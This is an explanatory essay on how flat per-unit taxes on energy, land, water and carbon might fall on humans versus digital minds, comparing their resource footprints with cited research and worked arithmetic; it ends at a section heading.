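# Taxes on the energy, land, water and carbon that human bodies use, in a society shared with digital minds

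## What would it mean to tax a body's footprint?

A footprint is the energy, land, water or greenhouse gas emissions associated with one person, mind or task, within a stated boundary. Governments already tax parts of it, most visibly the carbon in fuel. Such taxes usually charge everyone the same rate, which is a good part of their appeal. A pensioner pays the same carbon tax on a litre of petrol as a banker.

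Digital minds, which run on computer hardware, could turn out to need far less energy, land and water apiece than humans do. In a society where most minds had no bodies, a flat charge on each kilowatt-hour or hectare would then make each person pay much more than each digital mind, because people have to eat, keep warm and live somewhere. No government has proposed such a tax on human bodies, and digital minds of this kind do not yet exist. In the closest tax research, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out how a state might tax autonomous AI systems, rather than humans, once these systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources.

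### Digital minds and emulations

Researchers define "digital mind" differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, counts only computer systems capable of subjective experience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses outward traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether such a system feels anything. The looser definition is enough for a question about tax. Whether a digital mind has experiences matters a great deal to what others owe it, but its tax bill depends only on what it uses, and its political weight depends on whether the law lets it own property, vote or draw benefits.

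An emulation is a digital mind that works as a copy of a particular brain. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes making one by scanning a human brain and running a computer model with the same connections. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use a stricter definition, which requires an emulation to reproduce the inner causes of a brain's behaviour, at some chosen level of detail, and not just the behaviour. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can write in the diarist's style but will most likely invent an answer if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

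Nobody can do this for a human brain. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest brain map so far, which covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many. The startup Eon Systems says it connected a fly brain emulation of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Shiller calls digital minds "for now, largely hypothetical". The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought the first ones would probably be built by machine learning, the method behind today's AI, rather than by emulating brains. Their median estimate put the chance of any digital mind by 2050 at 50%, though Caviola and Saad warn that people who take the subject seriously were probably over-represented in the sample.

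The scenario also assumes that digital minds far outnumber people, because software is easy to copy. Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) describes a population that grows as fast as factories can make the hardware to run it. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson imagines competing clans of emulations with billions or even trillions of members each. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that such minds could "vastly outnumber humans" in a fairly short time.

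These arguments concern what copying makes possible. Shiller used likely demand and chip supply to estimate how many digital minds there will be, possibly hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. The world has about eight billion people, so Shiller's central estimate is closer to parity than to a human minority of one in a thousand. The scenario assumes trillions of digital minds, and anyone who relies on that number should say that it is an assumption.

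### Charging by the unit

A per-unit tax is a fixed amount for each kilowatt-hour, tonne, cubic metre or hectare, whoever uses it. An everyday example is a tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of the gas, so a tax of $100 a tonne adds about $0.23 to the price of a litre, as Ritchie and Rosado (2026) calculate in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?* If petrol costs $1.50 a litre, that is a rise of around 15%. Most real charges are much lower. The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) reports an average carbon price of nearly $21 a tonne, or about five cents per litre of petrol.

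Economists justify the charge by pointing to an externality, which is harm that a user does to others without paying for it. Drivers, for example, do not pay for the damage their exhaust does to other people's harvests. A Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou, is a per-unit tax equal to the external harm done by one more unit. If a litre of petrol costs *p* before tax, and burning one more litre does *d* of harm to other people, the tax is *d* and the driver pays *p* + *d*. The difficulty is finding *d*. Ritchie and Rosado cite a database of around 11,500 estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, with a median of $103 and a mean of $165.

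A Pigouvian tax charges for harm, while a per-unit tax in general charges only for use, which can be a poor measure of harm. A kilowatt-hour from a coal plant does far more damage than one from a solar panel, yet a flat tax on electricity treats them alike. A legislator could defend that flat tax as climate policy, but the defence would weaken as coal plants closed.

Tax incidence means who ends up bearing a tax, as distinct from who hands over the money. A fuel company may send the carbon tax to the treasury and recover it from drivers. How much it recovers depends on which side of the market can more easily walk away. For a small tax in a competitive market, the textbook result is

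buyers' share of the tax = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

where *S* is the percentage by which sellers cut supply when the price they receive falls by 1%, and *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price they pay rises by 1%. With *S* at 1 and *D* at 0.25, buyers bear 80% of the tax. If *D* is zero they bear all of it. Subsistence use, the resource use without which a being cannot live, has a *D* very close to zero, at least until the buyer's money runs out.

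Under the formula, people also have a stake in taxes they are never billed for. When a data centre's electricity is taxed, the data centre passes the cost on to its customers if they have no good substitute for its computing. Human households exempted from an energy tax would therefore still pay part of it indirectly.

Land is the opposite case, since a tax cannot shrink its supply. *S* is zero and the landowner bears the tax, even if the tenant makes the payment. Economists call income from owning land economic rent, meaning income from something whose supply would be the same without that income. A land value tax targets this rent by taxing what a site would be worth without its buildings. It is easy to confuse with a charge per hectare, which ignores the site's value.

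A charge on land area and a tax on land value can produce very different bills. In an invented example, a hill farm has 50 hectares whose bare land would sell for €250,000, and a city plot of 100 square metres (0.01 hectares) is worth €1 million. A charge of €1,000 per hectare costs the farm €50,000 a year and the city plot €10. A land value tax of 2% costs the farm €5,000 and the city plot €20,000.

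A per-hectare charge goes up when a legislature raises it, but a land value tax bill goes up without a vote whenever someone else would pay more for the site. In a digital economy, that could be an operator of computer servers. A household's tax could climb for years without any change in how it lived.

### The body, the life around it and the ground beneath

"Taxing the human footprint" could mean taxing any of three things, and much of what is true of one is false of the others.

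The narrowest footprint is that of the body itself: the food it burns, the carbon dioxide it breathes out and the heat it gives off. People can do very little to reduce any of this, so a tax on it would work much like a poll tax, a fixed sum for being alive. Today's carbon taxes don't cover these things. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that Ireland's carbon tax applies to motor fuels and to other carbon-based fuels such as coal, gas, home heating oil and briquettes. There is a good physical reason to leave out breath, since plants only recently took its carbon from the air.

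A person's footprint also includes the housing, farmland and transport that support the body. People can reduce this part by insulating a house, eating less beef or taking the bus, but only so far, because everyone needs some shelter and some cropland. A tax on household energy therefore falls partly on choices and partly on needs, and the meter records only the total.

The last part of the footprint is land. Humans and servers both occupy it, though servers have less need for open space. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". If he is right, who pays a land tax would depend mostly on how it is calculated. A land value tax might stay low outside those cities, because land there might stay cheap, but a charge per hectare would fall mostly on humans, who would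 be spread across the countryside.

### The worry as a chain of premises

Expropriation is the taking of property by public power, openly or through measures with the same effect. The worry about footprint taxes concerns the less open sort. A rule that never mentions humans might in the end take what they own. The argument needs five premises, and the sections that follow test each link:

1. Each person uses more of the taxed resource than each digital mind does.
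2. People cannot cut their use below what a body needs.
3. A tax at one rate for all looks neutral, so it meets less resistance than an open levy on humans would.
4. The revenue goes to others and does not return to the people who paid it.
5. Repeated increases exhaust human wealth.

The first premise is about use per mind, not total use. Suppose eight billion people each used 100 units of energy and eight trillion digital minds each used one, an invented ratio. The digital minds would pay about 91% of the tax, but each human would pay a hundred times as much as each digital mind. Either side could cite a true figure to call the tax fair or unfair. Shulman and Bostrom argue that hardware for a digital mind will probably come to cost much less than the upkeep of a human brain and body. They imagine the energy one person uses in a month running ten digital minds for a year, but this is a conjecture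 about future machines.

The second is plainly true of bodies, and may be true of some digital minds as well. In the MIT IDE interview, Hanson expects wages for emulations to fall until they barely cover the cost of existing, while humans, who must all retire, are collectively rich. An energy tax in that world could ruin many emulations before it hurt a human with decent investments. Unlike people, though, emulations can reduce their needs by running more slowly, because a slower mind needs less hardware. In Hanson's scenario, they retire to slower speeds at the end of their careers.

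"Neutral", in the third premise, can describe the tax's rate or its burden. A per-unit tax has a neutral rate because everyone pays the same amount per unit. Its burden depends on how much of the taxed resource each payer needs and how much money each payer has. The premise amounts to a prediction that lawmakers and courts will consider only the rate.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise. If the treasury refunded each person's tax in full, nobody's wealth would shrink, however high the rate. So it matters who decides where the money goes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that under ordinary democratic principles, a digital supermajority would control transfer payments and the system of property. A majority able to keep the revenue might still have reasons to share it.

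The fifth premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let a person own wealth *W* that earns a return *r* each year, spend *c* on living costs before the tax, and use *q* units taxed at *t* each. With no other income and no rebate, the person's wealth falls when

*tq* + *c* > *rW*

Someone with €500,000 earning 4% receives €20,000 a year. If living costs are €15,000, that person can pay €5,000 in tax indefinitely. A tax of €10,000 would reduce the capital, and by more each year, because a smaller capital earns less. But Hanson also expects humans to "get richer fast", so a tax would deplete their capital only if it outpaced that growth. That would happen first to people who own little, even if humans were comfortable on average.

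Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if expropriations and revolutions happened as often as they have historically, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive implausibly many of them in an ordinary lifetime.

Governments sometimes stop planned carbon tax increases. Irish law required the carbon tax to rise every year until it reached €100 a tonne in 2030, and in October 2025 the government raised it by €7.50 to €71. A year later it cut the rate on home heating oil and gas and paused the increases on petrol and diesel, giving up €177 million a year in revenue, according to The Irish Times' *The Government won't raise carbon tax again* (2026). It presumably did so in part because Irish voters have homes to heat and cars to fill. An electorate made up mostly of digital minds would have much less reason to object to the increases.

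## How do the footprints of a human and a digital mind compare?

The worry's first premise is that each person uses more of the taxed resource than each digital mind does. For energy, this depends heavily on what counts as a person's use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and the whole body on about 100, but the world economy uses about 2,500 watts per person. A digital mind drawing 300 watts would use about three times as much power as a human body, but only about an eighth of the economy's use per person.

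A watt measures how fast something uses energy. At 100 watts, a human body uses 100 watt-hours every hour, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly the energy in 2,100 kilocalories of food.

### What one person uses

The 2,500 watts are primary energy, meaning the energy in fuels before engines and power stations convert it, plus the output of sources such as wind and sunlight. The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes yearly world statistics, put global use at about 620 exajoules in 2023. Dividing that by eight billion people and the seconds in a year gives just under 2,500 watts each. Most of this energy never passes through a household meter, because it makes steel, moves freight and heats offices. Use per person also varies widely. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, give 88,200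 kilowatt-hours a year per American, or about 10,000 watts.

Food accounts for most of the land and water a person uses. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts about 4.8 billion hectares of farmland worldwide, two thirds of it pasture. *The Water Footprint of Humanity* (Hoekstra and Mekonnen, 2012) puts the average person's water footprint at 1,385 cubic metres a year between 1996 and 2005, 92% of it from farming. Most of that water is rain that evaporates from fields. For carbon, *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) uses a world average of 4.7 tonnes per person a year. Methane, nitrous oxide and forest clearing bring the total to about 7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

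| Resource | World average per person | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brain power | about 20 watts | the brain alone |
| Metabolic power | about 100 watts | all the food a body burns |
| Primary energy | about 2,500 watts | all fuel and power in the economy |
| Farmland | about 0.6 hectares | 0.2 hectares of cropland, the rest pasture |
| Water | about 1,385 cubic metres a year | mostly rain on fields |
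| Carbon dioxide | about 4.7 tonnes a year | mostly fossil fuels |
| All greenhouse gases | about 7 tonnes a year | adds methane, nitrous oxide and land clearing |

None of these rows includes the carbon dioxide that people breathe out, because crops had only recently taken that carbon out of the air. A person breathes out around a kilogram a day, which comes to nearly three billion tonnes a year for eight billion people. An inventory that counted this as an emission would also have to count crop growth as a removal, and the two entries would roughly cancel. Compilers of national inventories therefore assume that annual crops release as much carbon as they absorb. They do count the emissions from burning diesel in tractors, using gas to make fertiliser and clearing forest for pasture.

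Breath also contains methane and nitrous oxide, which crops do not absorb from the air as they do carbon dioxide. Microbes in the gut and mouth produce both gases. Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Measurements of methane and nitrous oxide in human breath and the development of UK scale emissions*, took 328 breath samples from 104 volunteers. Every volunteer breathed out nitrous oxide, and 31% breathed out methane. Scaled up to the British population, breath accounted for about 0.05% of the country's methane emissions and 0.1% of its nitrous oxide emissions. That is less than a kilogram of carbon dioxide equivalent per person a year, against a total footprint of several tonnes. A tax on what bodies themselves emit would therefore serve almost no climate purpose.

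### What today's AI uses

No digital mind exists to measure, but the energy use of AI systems gives a rough idea of what hardware can do now. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the electricity that AI systems use per task and adjusts them so that all include the chips, the rest of the server, and cooling. In the adjusted estimates, a short chat answer uses 0.34 watt-hours, with a range from 0.16 to 0.99. An answer from a model that first reasons at length uses 4.7 watt-hours. A human body uses 0.34 watt-hours in about 12 seconds and 4.7 in just under three minutes.

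These figures are for typical requests, and they are a poor guide to total use. Suppose nine requests take 0.3 watt-hours each and the tenth takes 5. Multiplying the typical 0.3 by ten gives 3 watt-hours, but the ten requests actually use 7.7. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, found the same pattern in a simulation of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They drew requests of six kinds, from casual chat to deep problem-solving, and computed the energy each would need on Nvidia's H200 chips. The median request took 0.297 watt-hours and the mean was 0.797. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity.

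The error was larger for a modelled university with 20,000 students. Software that acts on a user's behalf can turn one visible question into many calls to the AI model. Multiplying the number of calls by the median captured about 33% of the electricity at present levels of use, and only 14.5% in a scenario for 2030 where such software is common. The mix of requests was an assumption, but the underlying model of the hardware predicted its speed to within a factor of two on 12 of 13 benchmarks held back for testing.

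A mind that thinks all day is less like a typical query than like an AI agent, a system that works through a long task by calling a model again and again. Bahi estimates that one task handed to an agent uses 150 watt-hours, and a software developer working with coding agents all day uses about 2,150. Both numbers rest on the logs of just two people, and both depend on how much energy a model uses to re-read text it has already processed, which no provider discloses. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that such re-reading made up 94.8% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the coding sessions it studied, so the missing figure matters a great deal. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, whose log was one of the two, assumed that re-reading could use anywhere from 1% to 25% as much energy as reading new text. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a repost of Hausfather's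 analysis, notes that the tiny figures for single queries seem at odds with forecasts that AI data centres will use around 12% of American electricity by 2030.

Researchers can measure an agent's energy use directly when its model runs on a local machine. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), each attempt at a power-system problem used between 42 and 102 watt-hours, on a device that drew an average of 25 to 34 watts, only a little more than a human brain. Small coding agents in *AgentStop* (2026) used about 3 watt-hours on each task they failed. These tests show that a useful agent can run on roughly as much power as a brain, but they don't show that a digital mind could, because the models were much smaller than the best ones.

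The developer's 2,150 watt-hours average about 90 watts over 24 hours, slightly less than the developer's own body uses. Over an eight-hour working day, they average about 270 watts. Neither number is the footprint of one digital mind, since a developer may run several agents at once, or none for hours.

### People and AI at the same task

Another way to compare footprints is to estimate what a person and an AI system would each emit doing the same job. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) did this for writing a 250-word page in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*. They assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour, so the page takes about 50 minutes, and they counted 50 minutes' worth of the writer's total annual emissions. That is about 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for an American, at 15 tonnes a year, and 180 grams for an Indian, at 1.9 tonnes.

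For ChatGPT they estimated 2.2 grams a page. Most of this, 1.84 grams, was a share of the emissions from training the model, which they assumed OpenAI retrained every month. The rest came from an informal estimate they found online. Overall, AI emitted between 130 and 1,500 times less than a human per page of text, and between 310 and 2,900 times less per illustration. The writer's laptop alone emitted 27 grams over the 50 minutes, more than the AI system did.

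Ren and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, repeated the exercise more cautiously. They compared a 500-word page by an American with one by Llama-3-70B, a mid-sized model from Meta. To avoid favouring the model, they counted only household electricity for the human, leaving out travel, work and food, and doubled the model's carbon and water to allow for making the hardware. The model's footprint was still far smaller, at 0.020 kilowatt-hours of energy against 0.85 for the human, 15 grams of carbon dioxide against 800, and 0.14 litres of water against 5.7. The American used 44 times as much energy as the model, while an Indian writer, who uses much less electricity at home, used 3.4 times as much. They warn that larger models could use more energy than people do, especially people in India.

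The International Society for Industrial Ecology's blog post *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression* objects that the first study's headline finding can easily be used to play down the environmental impact of language models. A more basic problem is that when a company gives a writer's job to a machine, the writer still eats, heats a home and drives. The footprint that the study attributed to the writer's page continues, and the machine's footprint is added to it. Tomlinson and colleagues concede that the time people gain may bring "new unexpected environmental costs".

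Ren and colleagues defend the method by arguing that an employer is "renting a portion of that person's life" and pays a salary that supports the whole person, not just the calories spent on typing. They argue that environmental accounts should also cover the whole person. This is a reasonable way to assign blame for a writer's emissions during office hours, but it doesn't show what would happen to total emissions if software took over the writing.

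The table keeps the page and the model the same and changes only the definition of the writer's energy, to show how much the comparison depends on that definition. It uses 1 hour and 40 minutes of writing and the 20 watt-hours that Ren and colleagues estimated for the model.

| What counts as the writer's energy | Energy for one page | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 33 watt-hours | 1.7 times |
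| Whole body | 170 watt-hours | about 9 times |
| American household electricity | 850 watt-hours | 44 times |
| All American primary energy | 17,000 watt-hours | about 860 times |
| What automation would save | 0 to 125 watt-hours | 0 to about 6 times |

In the last row, the writer goes on living as before, so automation saves at most the electricity of a 75-watt laptop that stays off while the model works. If the writer uses the laptop for something else, automation saves nothing. If the page were hard enough to need an agent that uses 150 watt-hours, the machine's 44-fold advantage over American household electricity would fall to about sixfold.

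At least one study found the opposite. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) compared people who solved programming-contest problems by hand with people who used a language model, and found that the assisted approach had a significantly higher carbon footprint. The model could not fully solve half of the tasks, so people had to finish them. Models have become much better at programming since then, so a repeat of the study may not find the same result. It still shows that a machine's low energy use per page saves little if a person has to redo the work.

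The dispute over tasks is only partly relevant to a tax on footprints, because a person pays an energy tax on a whole year of living, whether or not they write anything. The tax would therefore be based on something close to the whole-life accounting that Ren and colleagues defend, even though that accounting is a bad way to predict how automation affects the climate.

### The energy to "train a human"

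Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar comparison at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Asked about the electricity that AI needs, he replied that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). He said that a person needs 20 years of food to become smart, and that some 100 billion ancestors first had to learn how to avoid predators and do science. Altman thinks the fair comparison is between the energy a person and a trained model each use to answer a question. He said AI has "probably" caught up on that measure.

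Many people disliked Altman's remark. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) quotes Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, who did not want to see technology equated with human beings. Vembu objects to making the comparison at all, and no measurement can settle that. Altman's numerical claim is about where to draw the boundaries of each footprint, and it can be checked.

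A person using 100 watts for their first twenty years needs about 17,500 kilowatt-hours of food. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, as much energy as the food for about 73 people over those twenty years. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.2 million kilowatt-hours for its successor, GPT-4, which would feed about 410 people for the same period. If we count a child's share of the whole economy's energy, the two training runs correspond to about 3 and 16 people. A company can train a model once and then run as many copies as it likes, whereas every child has to start again, and this gives software a larger advantage than any saving on a single answer.

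Counting the energy used by 100 billion ancestors does not help the argument. Language models learned from what those people and their descendants wrote, so that energy should be counted toward the machine's total as much as the student's.

Altman's preferred comparison, between a trained person and a trained model, mostly supports his claim. A chat answer uses 0.34 watt-hours, about as much energy as a brain uses in one minute. The equivalent brain time is 14 minutes for a reasoning answer and seven and a half hours for an agent's task. A model uses less energy than a brain if the person would need longer than these times to do the same work. Many chatbot questions would take a person more than a minute to answer well. The advantage is much less clear for agents, because many of the tasks people give them would take a skilled worker less than a working day.

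### A mind that runs all day

A digital mind would run continuously, not just when someone asks it a question. Multiplying the number of calculations a brain-like mind needs each second by the energy a chip uses for each calculation gives an estimate of its power use. Both numbers are uncertain, but the number of calculations is far more uncertain.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith based one estimate on the signals passing between neurons. A brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and a computer might need between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. After comparing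 this with other methods, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21.

That estimate is for a mind that performs as well as a brain by any means. An emulation has to copy how a particular brain works, which can take far more computation. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, estimates that this would take 10^18 operations a second if modelling the firing of neurons is enough, 10^22 if the model must also include the electrical behaviour along each neuron's branches, and 10^25 if it must include the chemistry of metabolism. Experts at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected the requirement to fall within this range.

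The choice of chip matters less, but the precision of its arithmetic matters quite a lot. Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki (2026), in *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026*, list Nvidia's B300 among the leading AI chips, with a power rating of 1,400 watts. By Nvidia's specifications, it can do about 15 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 different values, or about 5 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers. A mind that needs 10^15 operations a second would therefore use 93 watts at 4-bit precision and 280 watts at 8-bit. On the older A100 chip, which Tomlinson and colleagues describe as doing 1.25 × 10^15 operations a second on 400 watts, the same mind would use 320 watts.

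Real machines are less efficient than their specifications suggest. Garland and Heneghan assume that chips reach 40% of their peak speed while servers draw 70% of their rated power. In Google's data centres, according to Bahi, the AI chips account for 58% of the energy used to produce a chatbot's answer, and the rest goes to other parts of the server, idle machines and cooling. Together these corrections roughly triple the power needed for a given amount of computation (0.7 ÷ 0.4 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 3).

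| Estimate of what a mind needs | Operations a second | Power with 4-bit numbers | Power with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low | 10^13 | 3 watts | 8 watts |
| Carlsmith, central | 10^15 | 280 watts | 840 watts |
| Carlsmith, high | 10^17 | 28 kilowatts | 84 kilowatts |
| Emulation, neurons firing | 10^18 | 280 kilowatts | 840 kilowatts |
| Emulation, electrical detail | 10^22 | 2.8 gigawatts | 8.4 gigawatts |
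| Emulation, metabolism | 10^25 | 2.8 terawatts | 8.4 terawatts |

The central estimate is that a digital mind on current hardware uses 280 watts, which is more than a brain (20 watts) or a body (100 watts) but less than a person's average share of the world economy's power use (2,500 watts). It is close to the 270 watts that the coding agents averaged over a working day. Agreement this close is partly luck, but two very different methods did produce similar figures.

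Even the simplest brain emulation would use as much power as about 110 average people, and one with full electrical detail would need several large power stations. Emulations would probably also need more precise numbers than AI chips are built for. The German supercomputer JUPITER does about 10^18 operations a second on 64-bit numbers and draws 15.87 megawatts, according to Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki. Emulating one brain at the level of neurons firing would occupy the entire machine and use as much power as 6,300 people. The premise is therefore false for emulations on today's hardware. People who worry about trillions of cheap emulations are assuming much better computers, much simpler emulations, or both.

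The comparison with 2,500 watts also slightly understates the machine's relative energy use, because the human figure is primary energy and the machine's is electricity. A coal or gas plant turns only about 40% of its fuel into electricity, so 280 watts at the socket can require 700 watts of fuel, and 840 watts can require 2,100. With 8-bit numbers and fossil power, a digital mind would use nearly as much energy as an average person. The machine's figure is also based on the number of operations, but Garland and Heneghan note that large language models often spend their time waiting for data to arrive from memory. A mind that had to consult a lot of memory at every step could therefore need more power than its arithmetic implies.

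### Faster minds and more copies

People all think at roughly the same speed, so a person's annual footprint is also their footprint per year of experience. For digital minds, the two can differ. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware, and they cite Hanson's argument that the cost would at first rise roughly in line with speed. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would then draw 280 kilowatts instead of 280 watts. It would pay more energy tax each calendar year than a hundred average people, but its tax per year of experience would be the same as at human speed.

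Shulman and Bostrom think the benefit of a longer life should be measured in experienced time, which an electricity meter doesn't record. The first premise compares annual use, so it fails for fast minds even where the hardware is very efficient. A legislature could truthfully describe these minds as the heaviest energy users in the country, or say that humans use far more energy per thought. A mind could cut its bill by slowing down, as Hanson's retired emulations do, but only until its idle hardware used more energy than its thinking.

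Computers can serve many users of the same language model together, loading the model from memory once for all of them. A thousand near-identical digital minds could likewise share hardware and use less energy than a thousand different ones, though the saving would shrink as the copies learned different things. Copies also share the energy used in training. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 7.2 million kilowatt-hours, which divided among a million copies is 7.2 kilowatt-hours each, about the energy in three days of a person's food.

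Footprints per mind are hard to compare because it is unclear how to count digital minds. Eight copies of one mind that merge their memories every evening could count as eight taxpayers or one. Counting them as one would make the average footprint eight times as large, even though the copies would use the same amount of resources.

### Land, water and carbon

The case that digital minds use fewer resources than humans is weakest for energy. It is much stronger for land and water, because digital minds do not eat.

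A digital mind that draws 280 watts would need 56 square metres of solar farm, on the cautious assumption that the farm averages 5 watts per square metre over the year. A mind that draws 840 watts would need 168 square metres. An average person uses 0.6 hectares (6,000 square metres) of farmland, of which 2,000 square metres are cropland. The solar farm also does not need good soil.

Ren and colleagues put water consumption for American data centres at 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour for cooling and 3.14 litres for generating the electricity, so a 280-watt mind consumes about 9 cubic metres a year and an 840-watt one about 27. The average person's water footprint is 1,385 cubic metres a year, including rain. About 150 of those come from rivers, lakes and aquifers, where a data centre would compete for water, and that is still several times what either digital mind consumes.

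A digital mind's carbon emissions depend on the grid that powers it. Using the carbon intensities that Garland and Heneghan list, a 280-watt mind causes about 0.9 tonnes of emissions a year on average American electricity, about 1.6 tonnes on Indian electricity, and about 60 kilograms on a low-carbon grid. Making the hardware adds to this. If it doubles the total, as Ren and colleagues assumed, the American figure rises to 1.9 tonnes, compared with 4.7 tonnes for the average person. Clean power would also lower the human figure, but not to the same extent, because cattle and fertiliser would still release methane and nitrous oxide. If all electricity were clean, a carbon tax would cost digital minds very little, and people would pay it mostly through their food.

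### How much better could hardware get?

Shulman and Bostrom conjecture that the energy one person uses in a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which means a person would use 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. If we count all of the person's primary energy, 2,500 watts, each mind could use only 21 watts. The central estimate for a mind using 4-bit numbers is about 700 watts of fuel, so hardware or software would have to improve roughly 33-fold. If we count only the person's food, each mind could use less than one watt, and the improvement would have to be more than 300-fold.

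A 33-fold improvement in energy efficiency is plausible, since Google reported one for its median chatbot prompt between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Bahi. Some of that gain will have come from better models and software as well as chips, and a gain that large is unlikely to happen every year. Garland and Heneghan cite estimates that AI systems could become 8 to 20 times more efficient by about 2030.

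The laws of physics allow chips to become far more efficient. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A B300 chip at its rated power uses about 9 × 10^-14 joules for each 4-bit operation, some 30 million times as much. But one operation erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, which is only a guess, chips could still become about 30,000 times more efficient before they reached the limit.

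At that limit, a mind needing 10^15 operations a second would run on 3 milliwatts and an emulation needing 10^18 would run on 3 watts, both much less than a brain uses. An emulation with full electrical detail, at 10^22, would still need about 29 kilowatts, more than ten average people use. Only reversible computing could reduce these figures further, because it avoids erasing information and so isn't subject to the limit, but nobody has built a large reversible computer.

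Landauer's limit also supports Carlsmith's doubt that a mind needs more than 10^21 operations a second. A brain runs on only 20 watts, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A simulation that needs more calculation than this is probably reproducing biological detail that isn't needed for thought. If so, the most demanding emulations in the table may need so much computation because nobody yet knows what can safely be left out.

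### Where the premise holds

A digital mind that needs only about 10^15 operations a second to run at human speed would plausibly use less land and water than a person, even on existing hardware. Better chips would widen the gap by reducing the digital mind's footprint, while people would still need farmland.

Whether a person or a digital mind would pay more energy tax depends on what the law taxes. A tax on all primary energy, passed on through prices, would cost the average person more than a 280-watt digital mind. A tax on household electricity alone might not. Ren and colleagues put home use at 4,437 kilowatt-hours a year for an American and 349 for an Indian, or about 510 and 40 watts on average. A 280-watt mind uses less than the American but seven times as much as the Indian, and an 840-watt mind uses more than both. The world's poor could therefore be the first people to use less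 electricity than digital minds, and to gain from a tax that returned its revenue equally.

Hardware would have to become about three times more efficient before a digital mind at the central estimate used less power than a human body, which uses 100 watts, and 14 times more efficient before it used less than a brain. The simplest emulation in the roadmap would need a 110-fold improvement even to match a person's 2,500 watts, counting only electricity, and one with full electrical detail would need about a million-fold improvement.

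## When would a tax on energy, carbon, water or land be efficient?

A tax can fall mostly on people and still be efficient, because efficiency concerns total gains and losses, not who bears them. Economists call a tax on a harmful activity efficient if it stops the uses that do more harm than good and leaves the rest alone. They call a tax meant only to raise money efficient if it changes behaviour as little as possible. Taxes on bodily needs such as food and warmth do badly by the first definition but well by the second, because they do little to reduce harm but raise money dependably.

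The Pigouvian rule, that the tax should equal the harm from one more unit, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a user gets a benefit *B*(*q*) from *q* units, each of which costs *p* to supply, and does harm *H*(*q*) to others. The net gain to everyone is

*B*(*q*) − *pq* − *H*(*q*)

This is largest when *B*′(*q*) = *p* + *H*′(*q*), where the prime means the change from one more unit. A user who pays a tax *t* keeps buying until *B*′(*q*) = *p* + *t*. The two conditions match when *t* = *H*′(*q*). The revenue cancels out of the sum because the treasury gains what the user pays in tax.

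If a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents to supply and does 3 cents of harm, a 3-cent tax ends the uses worth between 10 and 13 cents, which are worth less than their full cost. If the kilowatt-hour does no harm, the same tax ends the same uses, even though each was worth more than it cost. When the market price of a resource already covers its full cost, including its scarcity, a further tax corrects no inefficiency.

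### Carbon and its victims

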